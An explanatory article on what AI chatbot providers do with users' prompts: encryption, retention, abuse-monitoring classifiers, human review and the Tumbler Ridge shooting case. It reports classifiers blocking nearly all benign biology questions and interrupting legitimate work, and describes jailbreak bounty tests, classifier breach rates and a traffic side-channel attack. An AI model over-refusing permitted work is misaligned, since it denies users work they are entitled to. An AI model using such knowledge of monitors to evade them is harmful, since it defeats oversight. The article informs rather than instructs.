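# Can AI chatbot providers read your prompts? Abuse monitoring, human review and training on conversations

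## What a provider receives when you send a prompt

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are hosted services. The model runs on computers that belong to the provider or to a cloud company, and the user's phone or laptop sends text there and displays the reply. The provider can normally read that text. Its software processes every message, and its staff or contractors read some of them. Switching off the use of chats for training ends only that use of the text, though users often assume it also stops the provider from processing and reading their messages.

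As of late 2026, OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT users lists four reasons authorised staff and outside contractors may open a user's content: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to provide support or troubleshoot, to handle legal matters, and to improve the model. Opting out of training removes only the last reason. In *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, the legal scholar Christakis compared the policies and interfaces of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek and found that all five providers retain the ability to have people read consumer conversations. Christakis also cites a British study in which 76 per cent of chatbot users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks.

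### From the device to the model and back

A prompt is whatever the user sends to the model, including files and images. The output is what the model sends back, and together they make up the content.

Suppose someone types a question about a blood test into a chatbot app. The app first opens a connection to the provider's server using Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption standard behind the "https" in web addresses. In an initial handshake, the two machines exchange key material from which both can compute the same secret keys, and the server presents a certificate to prove that it belongs to the company the app meant to reach. Each machine then encrypts what it sends and decrypts what it receives. Rescorla's *RFC 9846*, the July 2026 text of the standard, specifies that data on the connection is "only visible to the endpoints".

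The provider's server is one of those endpoints, so it receives the question about the blood test in readable form. TLS hides the question from whoever runs the café's wireless network and from the user's internet company.

Prompts are often decrypted at the edge of the data centre, on a load balancer, a machine that spreads incoming requests over many servers. Sometimes another company runs this equipment. When business customers send requests to OpenAI's American or European addresses, the network company Cloudflare decrypts them for OpenAI inside the chosen region. Text can end up in logs at this point without anyone planning it. *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's 2024 description of its AI cloud, gives the example of a load balancer that logs thousands of user requests wholesale during troubleshooting.

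After the load balancer, the prompt reaches the model and, usually, one or more classifiers, which are programs (often smaller AI models) that score content for a given kind of harm. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* documentation for business customers says that model serving, safety classifiers and abuse detection all process content "as part of normal operation". The model produces its answer a few words at a time, and the server encrypts each piece and streams it back to the app.

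A chatbot's server has to turn the words of a prompt into numbers and run them through the model, and Apple explains that the hardware needs unencrypted access to the request to do this. Messaging services such as Apple's iMessage can use end-to-end encryption, where only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys, because their servers only relay the data and don't need to decrypt it. Homomorphic encryption makes it possible to calculate on data without decrypting it, but according to *PCC* (2024), a review of Apple's design by the security firm Trail of Bits, it was then still too slow for AI models at the scale of a cloud service.

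Providers also encrypt what they store, which protects the data if someone steals a disk, but the company itself can still read it. Anthropic encrypts consumer conversations in transit and in storage, but designated members of its Trust & Safety team can open them when they need to enforce the company's usage rules.

### What travels with the text

A prompt arrives with metadata, which is information about the message rather than its words. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), updated on 10 September, lists the user's internet (IP) address, browser type, the date and time of the request, the device's name and identifiers, and the general area from which the device connects. The account adds a name, contact details, a date of birth and, for paying users, payment information. A prompt that mentions no names can therefore still be traced to a particular person.

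Rules that protect content may not cover metadata. For instance, business customers can arrange for OpenAI to store their content in a chosen region, but this does not apply to what the company calls system data, such as account details, usage statistics and billing records.

Some metadata is visible to outsiders too. TLS does not hide how long a message is, and a streamed answer is sent in small packets whose sizes and timing anyone on the network path can record. In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested how much this reveals. They sent 28 hosted models 100 phrasings of a question about the legality of money laundering, mixed with more than 11,000 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers to identify the topic from the encrypted traffic alone. For 17 of the models, they projected that an observer could identify 5 to 20 per cent of the conversations on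 the topic with no false alarms, even with 10,000 other conversations for every one on the topic. The attack does not recover the words, and the observer has to choose the topic and collect examples beforehand. Some providers have since added countermeasures, but none of the three kinds the researchers evaluated prevents the attack completely.

### Models on the user's own device

A small enough model can run on a phone or laptop. The prompt then doesn't have to leave the device, and the company that built the model receives nothing unless the app sends it separately. Apple also points out that outside researchers can inspect the device's hardware and software, but generally can't check a cloud provider's promise that it doesn't log certain data.

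An app that runs on the user's computer may still send prompts to a remote model. Developers run Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on their own computers, but it sends their prompts to Anthropic's servers. Other products process some requests locally and send others to a server. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) reports which tasks of Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features in Apple's operating systems, left a Mac running macOS 15.4. Proofreading and rewriting stayed on the machine, while summarising a text, turning it into a table and drafting a reply in the Mail app went to Apple's cloud. The system chose between them without telling the user and had no setting to allow only local models.

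Apple's cloud is an exception to the rule that a provider can read what it hosts. Apple designed it so that only certified servers can decrypt a request and its staff cannot see inside those servers. Deletion still depends on the servers' software, as Dittmar and colleagues note, because no cryptographic protocol can make a server delete data it has processed. The protection also ends when a user chooses to pass a request to an outside service such as ChatGPT, according to Axios' August 2026 report *What happens to the secrets you share with AI*. Meta has begun to roll out a comparable mode for its chatbot.

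### Four things that can happen to a prompt

Once readable text is on the provider's computers, the question "can they read it?" splits into four.

A provider can screen, store, read and train on the prompts it receives. Software does the screening as part of abuse monitoring, which checks content and account behaviour for breaches of the provider's usage rules. The software may flag content or an account, marking it as a possible breach. A person may read the text in a safety review, to decide whether flagged content breaks the rules, or in a quality review, to rate the model's answers so that the company can improve them. Quality reviews can include conversations that were not flagged. Training on the text means using it to change a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its answers. The training opt-out, a setting in the user's account, applies to the training of the provider's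 general models.

A provider's software can process a prompt without any employee reading it. Anthropic offers some business customers a log of each time an employee views their content. The log doesn't cover its automated classifiers, so an empty log means that no employee viewed the content, though software may have scanned all of it.

A provider can also screen content while storing almost none of it. Some approved business customers have zero data retention (ZDR), which means the provider does not store their content after processing a request, with listed exceptions. OpenAI still scans these customers' uploaded images for child sexual abuse material, but keeps an image for manual review only if its classifier detects a possible match.

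Providers often store conversations without training on them. ChatGPT's temporary chats don't appear in the user's history and aren't used to improve models, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. A person may read a conversation that no classifier has flagged if the user asked the support team for help. Training doesn't require a human reader, since a program computes the changes to the model's weights from large volumes of text. The only firm link among the four practices is that a provider must keep a conversation at least briefly before an employee can review it or a training run can use it.

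Opting out of training does not exclude every conversation from it. In *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, a help page for consumers, Anthropic reserves the right to use flagged conversations to improve its internal safety models.

### Why the kind of account matters

The same question, put to the same model, can fall under quite different rules depending on how it gets there.

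The provider's public policies and the user's settings govern consumer accounts, such as the free version of ChatGPT and Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans. Christakis found that all five providers in the comparison train on consumer chats by default.

A business account is governed by a contract between the provider and an organisation. By default, OpenAI does not train on content from ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu or its healthcare workspaces, although the organisation can choose to share data. However, OpenAI warns in its privacy policy that the administrators of a ChatGPT business account can access its members' content. An employee who asks a private question from a work account instead of a personal one may keep it out of training but allow their employer to read it.

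The third route is the API, the programming interface through which businesses and developers send prompts to a model from their own software. OpenAI has not trained on API data by default since 1 March 2023. The person typing may have no relationship with the model's provider. For example, a customer-service bot on a shop's website can pass each message to OpenAI under the shop's agreement. OpenAI's consumer privacy policy excludes content that OpenAI processes for business customers, so it does not cover the shopper's messages. The shop also receives the messages and may keep them under its own rules.

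Businesses can also use a model through a cloud company, for example Claude through Amazon Bedrock. The cloud company may then operate the service and control access to the content. Anthropic treats Bedrock and Google's managed version of Claude as partner-run platforms, and refers customers to those companies for records of who has viewed their data. But Anthropic provides its own access records for Claude Platform on AWS, a separate offering on Amazon's cloud. A customer using Claude on Amazon therefore needs to know which offering it uses to tell which company's rules apply.

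Privacy announcements can also be limited to certain account types. Anthropic specified in *Updates to our Privacy Policy* that its changes of 8 July 2026 applied to Free, Pro and Max accounts, but not to Team, Enterprise or its developer platform, which come under commercial terms.

### Application state and abuse monitoring logs

Providers store content for two unrelated purposes, and much of the confusion about deletion comes from treating them as one. In its API documentation, OpenAI distinguishes application state from abuse monitoring logs. Application state is data that a feature needs to work, such as chat history or an uploaded file that the model will use again. An abuse monitoring log is a record of content and classifier results that the feature doesn't need, but that the provider keeps to detect and investigate misuse.

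A single request can create an abuse monitoring log, application state, both or neither. Asking OpenAI's API to transcribe a recording creates neither. A simple text exchange through chat completions, the older of its two main text interfaces, creates a log entry but, apart from a few special cases, no application state. Uploading a file creates both. By default, OpenAI keeps the log for up to 30 days, and it stores the file itself as application state until the customer deletes it or it expires.

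ChatGPT's temporary chats follow the same pattern for consumers. The app saves no history for the user to see, but OpenAI may keep a copy elsewhere on its systems for safety purposes, so an empty chat list doesn't show that OpenAI has no copy.

Zero data retention (ZDR) keeps business customers' text out of OpenAI's abuse monitoring logs, but it does not turn off features that rely on saved data. A company with ZDR that uploads files, submits requests in batches or uses stored conversations may still leave content on OpenAI's servers as application state.

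## How software screens prompts for abuse

Providers run classifiers on almost all the text that reaches a hosted model. Even under the temporary zero data retention arrangement that Anthropic offers some business customers for its Fable models, real-time classifiers apply to all traffic, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

Screening software usually checks the prompt, checks the output as the model produces it, compares uploaded images with known child sexual abuse material, and tracks each account's behavior over time. Microsoft has published a fairly detailed description of its system for Azure OpenAI, the service through which it sells access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft hosts the models and does the monitoring itself, and OpenAI does not receive the prompts.

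### The check on the prompt

When a prompt reaches Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's classifiers assign it one of four severity levels in each of four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. If a level reaches the threshold configured for the customer's service, the system filters the content. Otherwise the prompt goes to the model and the user notices nothing. The severity levels also feed into a longer-term assessment of the customer.

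Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models that the company has prompted or retrained to detect particular kinds of violation. Several can run at once during a conversation, according to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company builds the ones that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developers first write a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that separates permitted topics (such as explaining high-school chemistry) from restricted ones (such as purifying restricted chemicals). A language model then generates many example prompts and answers of both kinds, which the developers use to train the classifier. The software inserts each user's prompt into a template that describes the task, and the classifier computes a score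 for how likely the prompt is to be harmful. The system acts if the score is above a threshold that the company chooses.

The classifier often processes more than the user's latest message. On Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, it also covers files, web search results, saved memories and content from connected services, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Text that someone else wrote, such as a passage in an uploaded report, can therefore trigger the classifier.

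Running a large classifier on every prompt takes a lot of computing power, so some providers start with a lighter one. OpenAI has used a fast classifier that only determines whether a prompt is about biology, and one that needs more computing power for the prompts that are. A student's harmless question about cell division could therefore get the second check.

A request with a high score may go to another model instead of being refused. As of October 2026, when a classifier flags a request to Opus 5 for help with offensive cybersecurity, such as writing code that exploits a security flaw, Anthropic can pass it to the less capable Opus 4.8. On Opus 5.5, flagged requests in areas of biology with both beneficial and dangerous uses go to Opus 5. The app tells the user about the switch and labels the answer with the model that produced it. If the user has turned switching off, the conversation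 pauses instead. No model answers attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning. Businesses that use the API have to set up switching themselves, and Anthropic tells them which category of classifier blocked a request.

A provider may switch models for reasons other than suspected abuse. In October 2025, OpenAI was also redirecting parts of conversations that showed signs of acute distress to models it considered better suited to them, according to its *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025).

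Providers sometimes set a classifier to catch requests that they expect to be harmless. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers blocked almost all biology questions. The company accepted that this would frustrate legitimate users because it judged that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. In August it rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier, which in its own tests cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85 per cent. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a remaining "safety margin" of requests that are very likely benign but still trigger the classifier, so a flag may mean only that a biology question comes close to a dangerous topic.

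### The check on the output

Azure OpenAI scores the model's answers as well as the prompts. Chatbots stream their answers, so a check run only at the end would either come too late or make the user wait.

Anthropic's 2025 output classifier computed a new score after each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model produced. The score estimated, based on the text so far, whether the complete answer would be harmful. If it passed a threshold, the system stopped the answer. During testing, Sharma and colleagues found an error in the surrounding software that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the output.

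Anthropic's output classifier processed the answer without the prompt, which can leave the answer's meaning unclear. For example, "Yes, at about 60 degrees" could be advice on baking or on making a poison. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that scores the answer together with the prompt.

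They also developed a cheaper check that uses calculations the chatbot has already made. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights, adds them up and converts the sum into a probability:

p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w the weights, b a constant, and σ a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The system averages the probe's results over recent tokens so that one odd word does not stop an answer. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or about 20,000 times as many.

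OpenAI also uses activation classifiers. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes them on two of the three GPT-5.6 models, where they monitor sensitive subjects and can stop an answer partway through. In some cases the system pauses while it runs another automated check, then either continues the answer or shows the message "This content can't be shown". OpenAI tells users that such a notice does not in itself mean the company has found a violation.

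In April 2026, OpenAI described three checks for image generation. Text classifiers screen the request before the image model starts, image classifiers screen any picture the user supplies, and a final check screens the finished image before the user sees it.

### What Anthropic's classifiers catch and what they cost

Anthropic has published unusually detailed test results for its weapons classifiers. Sharma and colleagues first offered people up to $15,000 per report to break an early version. They invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that organises security testing, and about 183 were active. The researchers were looking for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any question in a field. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about weapons. An automated grader counted an answer as a success if it contained at least half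 as much relevant detail as answers from a model without safeguards. No report succeeded on all ten questions in an estimated 4,720 hours of attempts. However, this version also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have used it in a product.

The researchers then trained a more practical version, using smaller models and a longer list of permitted topics. It reduced the success rate of a prepared set of jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons from 86 to 4.4 per cent. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, and added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. The paid testers did not attack this version, so the 4.4 per cent applies only to attacks that the researchers had collected or generated. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that outsiders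 in a bug bounty programme found one universal jailbreak against this first generation of classifiers.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four later designs. In their final system, a probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5 per cent of them to a larger classifier. A weighted sum of the probe's and classifier's scores then determines whether the model may answer. In the table, a serious breach is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons.

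| Design | Added computing cost (previous system = 100) | Serious breaches per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Previous system: separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

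The clearest improvement is that the final system needs less computing. Anthropic estimates that it would add only about 1 per cent to the computing needed for Claude Opus 4.

The evidence on safety is weaker than it looks in the table. Testers found one serious breach of the final system in about 198,000 attempts. They would have found fewer than two at the rate for the design in the row above, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers also changed the questions and payments between some tests.

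Anthropic says that the new system refuses 87 per cent fewer harmless requests than the original. That figure compares the new system's 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 percentage points measured for the original in 2025. Compared with the previous system in the table, the reduction is about a third, and both intermediate designs had lower refusal rates than the final one. Still, 0.05 per cent is low, at 500 refusals per million requests. Some of those refusals may have been justified, so the share of wrongly refused requests could be even lower.

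All these figures concern weapons capable of mass casualties. A classifier for harassment or fraud could have very different error rates, since the line between acceptable and abusive text is harder to define.

### Matching images against known abuse material

To detect child sexual abuse material, providers compare uploaded images with databases of images that specialists have already identified. The software computes a hash, a short string of characters derived from the picture, and looks for the same or a very similar hash in the database, so it does not need a copy of the illegal image. Some systems, such as Meta's PDQ, use hashes that change little when someone resizes or slightly alters a picture.

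The result is a match or no match. If there is a match, the provider can block the upload and report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports. NCMEC and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, supply companies with lists of hashes.

Hash matching cannot detect a new image, because the database has nothing to compare it with. To find new images, providers use classifiers, including Safer, from the non-profit Thorn. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, also recommends a Google tool that ranks images by how urgently a person should review them.

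From January to June 2026, Anthropic sent NCMEC 15,079 reports. Hash matching, which detects known images, led to 12,614 of them (84 per cent), and a classifier for new material led to 2,018. Another 193 concerned other forms of exploitation, such as grooming. The figures do not measure how much new material the classifier missed. Anthropic describes hash matching only for its own products, so a business that offers Claude through another cloud company cannot assume that the same check applies there.

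### Scoring an account over time

One harmful prompt may be a joke, a test or a misunderstanding, so Microsoft's abuse monitoring combines the results of many classifier checks for each Azure customer. The system computes a score for potential abuse based on how often the classifiers detect harmful content, how severe it is, whether the behaviour looks intentional, and whether it is becoming more frequent. A large volume of severe content raises the score, as do repeated attempts to get around the safeguards.

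If the score or an individual flag suggests abuse, the system may select a sample of the customer's prompts and outputs for review. By default, another AI model reviews the sample and confirms or rejects the first result. Microsoft does not store the text for this automated review. If the model's confidence is too low, an authorised employee may review the content instead. When the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who can usually explain or fix the problem. Microsoft can suspend customers who fail to act, or whose abuse is severe or repeated.

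Microsoft approves some customers with sensitive data for modified abuse monitoring, which removes human review and the storage that goes with it. Microsoft says automated review may still happen as the customer sends a prompt or the model generates an answer.

An Azure customer is usually an organisation, and one person can cause trouble for everyone who uses its software. In 2024 Microsoft previewed a dashboard that showed customers which of their users had a pattern of abuse, provided the customers sent information about those users with their requests (*Use Risks & Safety monitoring in Azure OpenAI Studio (preview)*).

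OpenAI has a similar arrangement for its models with advanced cybersecurity capabilities. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, the company may temporarily cut off access. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* advises businesses to attach a separate identifier to each of their users. OpenAI can then cut off a single user, after warnings and human review, but without identifiers it may cut off the whole organisation. For customers with zero data retention, it also blocks individual suspicious requests.

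An account's history can affect how the provider treats its harmless requests. If an account sent GPT-5.6 many risky requests about biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI could run extra checks on everything the account sent for a while, whatever the subject. For GPT-6 Astra, a model released later in 2026, OpenAI planned to refuse a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it considered higher risk. Two people can therefore send the same prompt to the same model and get different results. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned that the company's systems might also interrupt legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

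Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Users appealed 398,000 times, and the company reversed 42,000 bans, about one for every nine or ten appeals. This ratio is not the overall error rate, because most banned users did not appeal and those who did may have had stronger cases. The 11.4 million also includes bans for reasons other than prompt content, such as using Claude from a country where Anthropic does not offer it.

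### Studying usage in aggregate

Anthropic also uses software to study what people do with Claude in general. Its tool, Clio, groups millions of conversations by subject and describes the groups. *Clio* (2024) compares the tool to Google Trends, which shows what people are searching for without showing individual searches.

Clio first has a language model summarise some aspect of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, with instructions to leave out personal details. It groups similar summaries into clusters and removes those with too few conversations or users. The minimum might be 50 conversations. A model then writes a summary of each cluster, and another check grades that summary from 1 (contains names or other direct identifiers) to 5 (contains only general details).

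Analysts can see the summaries, such as "help with writing cover letters", and how common each kind of use is. They do not have to read the conversations, although the software processes the full text.

The protection depends partly on language models detecting personal details, both in the original conversation and in the final summary. If a model misses a detail in the conversation, the later check may miss it for the same reason. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) investigates whether someone can extract private information from Clio's results despite these protections.

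### Why most flags can be wrong

Abusive conversations are rare, so even an accurate classifier can produce far more false flags than true ones. If 100 of a service's 1,000,000 conversations are abusive, a classifier that catches 95 per cent of those 100 and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the rest will produce 95 true flags and about 5,000 false ones.

The classifier flags 95 abusive conversations and 0.5 per cent of the 999,900 harmless ones, or about 5,000. The share of flags that are correct is therefore 95 ÷ (95 + 5,000), or about 1.9 per cent.

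Suppose the service then runs a second classifier on the flagged conversations. It keeps 90 per cent of the true flags and 2 per cent of the false ones. This leaves about 86 true flags and 100 false ones, so about 46 per cent of the remaining flags are correct.

| Hypothetical service | Abusive conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| After one classifier | 95 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |
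| After a second classifier with independent errors | about 86 | about 100 | 46% |
| After a second classifier that keeps 20% of the false flags | about 86 | about 1,000 | 8% |

The 46 per cent depends on the two classifiers making independent errors, but in practice they may make the same ones. A detailed threat in a crime novel, for example, could trigger both. If the second classifier kept 20 per cent of the false flags instead of 2 per cent, only about 8 per cent of the remaining flags would be correct.

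It therefore helps to combine classifiers that work in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues found that scores from their probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than scores from two separate classifiers. They measured this on attempted jailbreaks, so the result is better evidence that the probe and the classifier catch different attacks than that they wrongly flag different harmless conversations.

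In the example, the second stage also discards nine or ten correct flags, so the service misses 14 or 15 of the 100 abusive conversations instead of five.

The hypothetical rate of 10 abusive conversations in 100,000 is close to some real estimates. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 in 100,000 of the model's replies would break the company's harassment policy. That figure covers replies rather than users' intentions, and OpenAI cautions that its automatic labels may be imprecise for such rare behaviour.

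How certain a provider needs to be about a flag depends on what the flag triggers. A mistaken flag wastes a little computing time if it only sends a request to a larger classifier, but it can do serious harm if it leads to a ban or a report to the authorities. Extra automated stages leave few enough cases for people to check. In the example, reviewers would have about 186 conversations to read instead of nearly 5,100.

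Amazon reported that in 2025 it scanned billions of items from the public web before using them to train its models, and sent NCMEC 1,098,047 reports of suspected child sexual abuse material without first having people review them. When people later reviewed the reports, they confirmed 4,376 and found that the other 1,093,671 (99.6 per cent) were false positives, which Amazon retracted. These were web images and videos, not users' prompts, but software that screens a very large number of prompts can also produce many false positives, even if its error rate is low.

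## When people read flagged conversations

People review some of the conversations that software flags for safety concerns. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) describes this process for ChatGPT. Trained staff assess the flagged conversation or account, decide whether the user has broken the rules, and in a small number of cases decide whether to tell someone outside the company.

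### From a flag to a decision

Suppose a ChatGPT user writes several long messages about an office shooting, and the software flags them. The user could be planning an attack or drafting a thriller. To find out which, the reviewer considers the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour over time. Earlier chats about plot and characters might clear the user, but only if the reviewer reads them. One flag can therefore expose messages that the software didn't flag.

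The reviewer can dismiss the flag, give it low priority, find a breach or pass the case on for a more detailed review. If the breach is serious enough for a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately. It may also ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Cases with signs of serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation, where staff assess the overall risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. If OpenAI judges that the risk to other people is imminent and credible, it notifies the police.

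Most enforcement, including bans for violence, involves only OpenAI and the user, who can appeal. However, OpenAI does not commit in this statement to telling users when someone has read their conversation and found nothing wrong, or when it has reported them to the police, so someone may have read a user's conversation without the user knowing.

Microsoft emails warnings about confirmed abuse on Azure to the customer, normally an organisation. The person who typed the prompt may not hear about the warning unless the organisation tells them.

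OpenAI handles signs of self-harm differently. An adult can name a trusted contact, and if a small team of trained reviewers sees a serious safety concern, ChatGPT sends that contact a short notice. According to OpenAI, the notice gives the general reason but no chat details or transcripts. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may also receive an alert after human review. They can't normally see the teenager's conversations, but OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would share the information parents or emergency responders needed to protect the teenager.

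Business accounts may be much less visible to reviewers. In an investigation of chatbots and mass shootings, Mother Jones (2026) quoted an unnamed AI industry source who called these accounts "a total blind spot" for threats of violence. OpenAI reserves the right to monitor them for safety, but the source doubted that providers had much motive to do so, since they often sell such plans by promising to examine content only in exceptional circumstances. This is one person's assessment, but a threat-assessment specialist told the magazine that most of about six recent cases involving chatbots concerned possible violence in corporate workplaces.

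### Who can open the text

Microsoft and Anthropic both restrict which employees can read flagged business content, but they describe different controls.

At Microsoft, an authorised employee has to request access to a flagged conversation, and a team manager has to approve the request. Under this "just-in-time" approval, as Microsoft calls it, employees get access only when a case requires it. They can then open the text only on a secure access workstation, a locked-down computer reserved for sensitive work. For Azure OpenAI resources in the European Economic Area, the reviewers must also be located there. Reviewers follow written guidelines to confirm or correct the software's decision.

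Anthropic describes its controls in *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which took effect on 9 June 2026. Covered Models are models the company applies extra rules to because of their capabilities. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the conversations the company retains under this policy. A small set of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag. The system records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter or suppress.

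A manager's approval can stop a curious employee before they read anything. A log helps the company catch that employee afterwards, if someone checks it. Anthropic does not specify in the article who checks its log or how often. Both companies may use both controls, but Microsoft does not mention an unalterable log, and Anthropic does not mention a manager's approval for each request.

Anthropic's promises apply only to organisations that had zero data retention and must now accept storage to use Covered Models. The article does not extend them to people with Free, Pro or Max accounts. OpenAI gives less detail about ChatGPT. It says that reviewers have limited access, work on secure systems and have duties of confidentiality.

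None of the three companies cites an outside audit of these controls in the documents that describe them. Outsiders therefore have to trust the companies about whether a Microsoft manager ever refuses a request, or how many people belong to Anthropic's "small set". Anthropic offers some business customers an access log that lets them ask about a specific event, but Anthropic produces that log itself. Eligible customers can also add encryption keys that they control, so they don't have to trust the reviewers as much.

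### OpenAI's 2025 statement on the police

OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) that it might report users to the police. The post is mostly about how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, but one paragraph describes what happens when the company detects users who are planning to harm others. It sends their conversations to a small team that is trained on its usage policies and can ban accounts. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI "may refer it to law enforcement".

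The company was not referring self-harm cases to the police at that time, citing users' privacy and the "uniquely private nature" of conversations with ChatGPT.

The paragraph angered people who thought OpenAI was reporting too much to law enforcement. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* criticised the company for placing it deep in a long post about mental health. Many users learned from the coverage that staff might read their conversations. Six months later, Canadian ministers were angry that OpenAI had not reported a user it had banned two months before publishing the post.

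### The Tumbler Ridge case

Over several days in June 2025, a ChatGPT user in British Columbia described scenarios involving gun violence. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account for what the company later called "furtherance of violent activities", according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*.

The account then went to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to refer the account to the police, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). About a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian authorities, according to *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Management decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account.

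OpenAI says the case fell below its threshold for referring a user to police, which was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. It told reporters that it had not identified credible or imminent planning, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect* (2026). It also weighed the user's privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause a family.

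On 10 February 2026, the user, by then 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at their home in the small town of Tumbler Ridge. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five pupils and a staff member before killing herself. About 25 other people were injured.

Once her name became public, OpenAI found that she had opened a second ChatGPT account. Its system for detecting banned users who return had missed her. OpenAI began contacting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), which polices Tumbler Ridge, two days after the attack. MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026), a news item posted by a Maryland state agency, reports that an RCMP spokesman confirmed the contact came only after the shooting. The Wall Street Journal made the 2025 ban public about ten days after the attack.

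Who made the decision in June 2025 is disputed. Thirty people who were at the school filed complaints against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 2 September 2026. They allege that the company's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended calling the RCMP, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "absolutely false" that the head of global affairs had taken part in the decision. Kwon said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and denied that public relations played any role.

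One of the complaints makes the claim about the head of global affairs "on information and belief", which means the plaintiff believes it but does not know it first-hand. Both sides accept that staff reviewed the conversations and that OpenAI did not call the police. They disagree about what the investigators concluded and who made the final decision. Internal records could settle both points if the cases go far enough.

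It is also hard to know what a call would have achieved. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) reports that British Columbia sued the company in California on 21 September, claiming that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". But the police already knew the family. In 2023 they went to the home after she started a fire, and at one point they confiscated guns there and later returned them. Authorities said those were not the weapons used in the attack. She had also spent time in hospital involuntarily.

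The police had earlier warnings and did not prevent the attack, so another warning might have changed little. But descriptions of gun violence from someone with that record would have meant much more to local officers than to an OpenAI reviewer, who probably knew nothing about the fire or the guns.

In September 2026, Mother Jones published what it described as conversations between the attacker and ChatGPT. It did not disclose its sources (The Canadian Press, *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats*, 2026). The federal government said the article raised "serious questions" about OpenAI (Vennavally-Rao, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*, 2026).

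### What OpenAI and Canada changed

Four federal ministers met OpenAI on 24 February 2026. Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that Evan Solomon, the AI minister, said afterwards that the company had presented no substantial new safety measures. O'Leary's letter followed two days later.

According to the letter, OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible. A case could now qualify for referral even if the user had not discussed a target, a means and a time, because people planning violence don't always type out all three. Under the new rules, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025. The company also promised a direct contact point for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on the thresholds its software uses to detect violence.

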